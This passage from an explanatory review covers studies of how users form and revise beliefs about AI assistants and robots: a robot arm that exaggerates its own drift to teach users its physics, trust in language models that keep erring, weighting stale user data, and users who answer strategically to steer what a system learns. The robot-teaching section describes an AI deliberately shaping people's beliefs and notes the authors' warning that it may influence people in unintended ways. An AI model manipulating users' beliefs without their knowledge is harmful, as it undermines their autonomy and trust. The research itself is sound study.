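Suppose the arm moves only half as far as she commands, but she starts out believing that it moves the full distance. She wants to move it 10 centimetres at a time, and each attempt halves the gap between her picture and the truth:

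| Attempt | Share of the command she thinks the arm carries out | Her command |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 10.0 cm |
| 2 | 0.75 | 13.3 cm |
| 3 | 0.63 | 16.0 cm |
| 4 | 0.56 | 17.8 cm |

Her commands show both what she believes and how quickly she is learning. A fixed model fitted to all four attempts would predict a command of 14.3 centimetres on the fifth, but she will command 18.8.

Tian and colleagues fit φ by maximum likelihood, as ASE does with its user model. But $z$ changes at every step, so the program would have to work out the person's best plan again each time. They avoid this with a *linear-quadratic approximation*. They assume that the next state is a linear function of the present state and command, $Ax+Bu$, and that the person incurs a quadratic penalty, $x^\top Qx+u^\top Ru$, for distance from the target and for effort. The best command then has a known formula, $u^*=-Kx$,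 where the matrix $K$ depends on the person's current beliefs about $A$, $B$, $Q$ and $R$. The person's actual commands are assumed to follow a bell curve around $u^*$. Every step is now a formula, so gradient descent can adjust φ. For $f$ itself they use a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, so they don't have to choose a learning rule in advance.

The robot can then plan actions based on how they will affect $z$. In the experiments, the arm carried out an equal mixture of the person's and the robot's commands, so the robot could influence what the person experienced.

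Tian and colleagues first tested this on simulated people, learning $f$ from 50 recorded attempts in each setting. Some learned a little from every error, while others learned only from errors above a certain size. The robot corrected their understanding of the physics much faster than they did alone, and about as fast as a robot that knew their true learning rule. It usually stopped intervening once their understanding was accurate, but it had to keep intervening in an arm task with people who ignored small errors.

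Another simulation shows how treating a person's goal as fixed can make a robot less helpful. A person wants to put an object in one of three trays but hasn't noticed that only one has room. A robot whose model allowed for people changing their minds pushed hard toward the right tray at first and less later. A robot whose model treated the goal as fixed pushed too weakly to change the person's mind, then stopped pushing and carried out their commands. The first robot did better only because Tian and colleagues had assumed that its information about the trays was correct. If that information had been wrong, the robot would have been just as effective at changing the person's mind.

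They then tested the method on a real robot arm with seven joints, which people steered by moving a finger in front of a webcam. The arm drifted in one direction, and participants had to guide it around four points on a table. The model of learning came from data on 12 people who learned without help. Another ten people each used the arm with and without active teaching, in varying order, for three attempts of about a minute. The robot began by exaggerating its drift. With teaching, participants' commands were closer to the best possible ones (F(1, 19) = 12.943, p = .001), but they did not feel they had performed better (p = .689) or understood the arm better (p = .299).

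This is good evidence that a robot can use a learned model of learning to help real people. But the robot mixed in its own commands throughout, so the study doesn't show how well people would have steered alone afterwards. The model also described an average learner. Tian and colleagues warn that if people have a bias the method leaves out, such as short-sightedness, the network will model its effects as learning, and the robot may then influence people in unintended ways.

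The altered tilt indicator and the teaching robot both exaggerate, but the indicator must keep doing so for as long as the pilot needs help, while the robot does so only briefly, so that the person can eventually manage without it. This makes the robot's approach better when help might end without warning.

### Trust after repeated errors

How much people change their beliefs after hearing a message also depends on how often its source has been right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model was either always right, right half the time, or always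 wrong. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer.

The table shows how often people adopted the model's answer in that fifth conversation. "Feedback" means they learned the correct answer after each conversation.

| Fifth question | Feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
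| One they were unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| One they had answered correctly and confidently | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| One they had answered correctly and confidently | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Even after making four errors in a row, all of which were pointed out, the model persuaded 61% of people on a question they were unsure about. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. Feedback had still reduced the model's influence. When it disagreed with participants during the first four conversations, its rate of persuading them fell from 56% to 35%. The rate probably rose to 61% because of the choice of question, since people had been very confident about the earlier ones. Without feedback, the model's record made no significant difference.

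Jones and colleagues found that people's trust in a model began high and fell when they saw it make mistakes. They had expected people to start out wary and come to trust a model that proved reliable. A Bayesian listener could behave similarly. Suppose she starts with as much trust as if she had seen the assistant give eight right answers and two wrong ones, so she expects it to be right with probability 0.80. Four more right answers raise this to 12/14, or 0.86, while four wrong ones lower it to 8/14, or 0.57. If she is then undecided between two answers and the assistant picks one, her belief in that answer becomes 0.86 or 0.57. If she got no feedback on the four earlier answers, her belief becomes 0.80 whether they were right or wrong.

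How strongly she updates therefore depends partly on her history with this assistant, and an estimate from one assistant may not apply to another. In the fourth experiment, which included feedback, some participants talked to GPT-5 and others to another person. GPT-5's final success rate was 55% when it had been right half the time and 90% when it had a perfect record. For human advisers, the same difference in record raised the rate only from 45% to 51%, which was not a significant increase.

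These percentages measure how often people switched answers, not how far their beliefs moved, and a model that gives arguments is more persuasive than a phone that says one word. With feedback, a bare hint from an assistant that had always been wrong changed only 6% of confident, correct answers. Feedback still matters for a blind walker, because the phone's mistakes will reduce her trust only if she can check whether there was really a fountain. Each mistake then gives the phone's next message less influence on her, even when that message is true.

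### Old data about a changed user

ASE adds each attempt to a growing dataset and weights all the data equally. This is the best use of the data if the user never changes, but it is slow to detect a change.

Suppose a phone has 50 readings of a user's update strength, α, each with a standard deviation of 0.6. Her true α was 0.8 during those readings, but it drops to 0.4 after the phone makes a bad mistake. After ten more readings, the equal-weight average will typically be 0.73. If each reading instead counts for 10% less than the one after it, the estimate will typically be 0.54. This weighting also raises the standard deviation of the estimate from 0.08 to 0.14, even while the user is not changing.

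It is better to discount old data when there is a known reason to, such as a mistake the user has noticed, a new detector or the end of a long period of help. The old records are still worth keeping, because in the tilt example they were the only evidence that the pilot had never needed help.

### Users who act to teach the assistant

A user who knows that the assistant is learning from her may act in order to influence what it learns. In a paper in the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), Katt and Kaski model people who do this when an AI system asks them questions. Most such systems assume that each answer depends only on the question and on what the person really thinks. Katt and Kaski instead assume that a person chooses answer $h$ to question $q$ with probability

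$$P(h\mid q,D,f)\propto e^{\,U(p_{\text{AI}}(D,q,h),\,f)}$$

where $f$ is what the person really thinks, $D$ is the record of earlier questions and answers, $p_{\text{AI}}$ is what she expects the system to believe after this answer, and $U$ is how much she would like it to believe that.

Katt and Kaski tested this with simulated users who scored options to help a system find the one they liked best. Users who understood the system gave scores that led it to good options much more efficiently than honest scores did. Users with a mistaken picture of the system made its performance worse. In a second test, users chose which items to label for a recommender system. One plausible strategy was to label favourites and near misses, but the system learned significantly more slowly from these labels than from labels on randomly chosen items. Katt and Kaski describe these results as preliminary, and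 no people took part.

The same behaviour would invalidate the formula that assistants use to infer an update rule from actions, because the formula doesn't account for a user's wish to be understood. With the newcomer who doesn't know where the fountain is, the phone would normally need about ten visits to reach odds of 20 to 1 that she is a newcomer. If she deliberately walks straight on each time to show that the word means nothing to her, it needs only about three.

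But a regular visitor might also walk straight on, because she thinks this will make the phone give more detail. After three visits, a phone that started with even odds would assign a 95% probability to her being a newcomer. It would then stop mentioning the fountain, the most useful landmark for her.

The newcomer's actions are also no longer independent of each other, given her beliefs about where she is. Once she thinks the phone has understood, she has no reason to keep demonstrating and will start turning right more often. Her beliefs about where she is and the messages are the same as before, so the phone will wrongly infer that her update rule has changed. To avoid this mistake, it would need to model what she thinks it has learned.

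*What Do You Think I Think?* (2026) describes an agent with such a model. It estimates when a person teaching it has a mistaken idea of what it knows, and gives feedback that takes the mistake into account. In an in-person study, people taught this agent more informatively than they taught simpler agents, and found its feedback more helpful. The model covered only two human biases, and its calculations would have to require much less computation before it could handle more complex tasks. A phone could use a simpler form of the idea by telling the user what it has concluded. If it said "I'll stop mentioning the fountain", the regular visitor could object.
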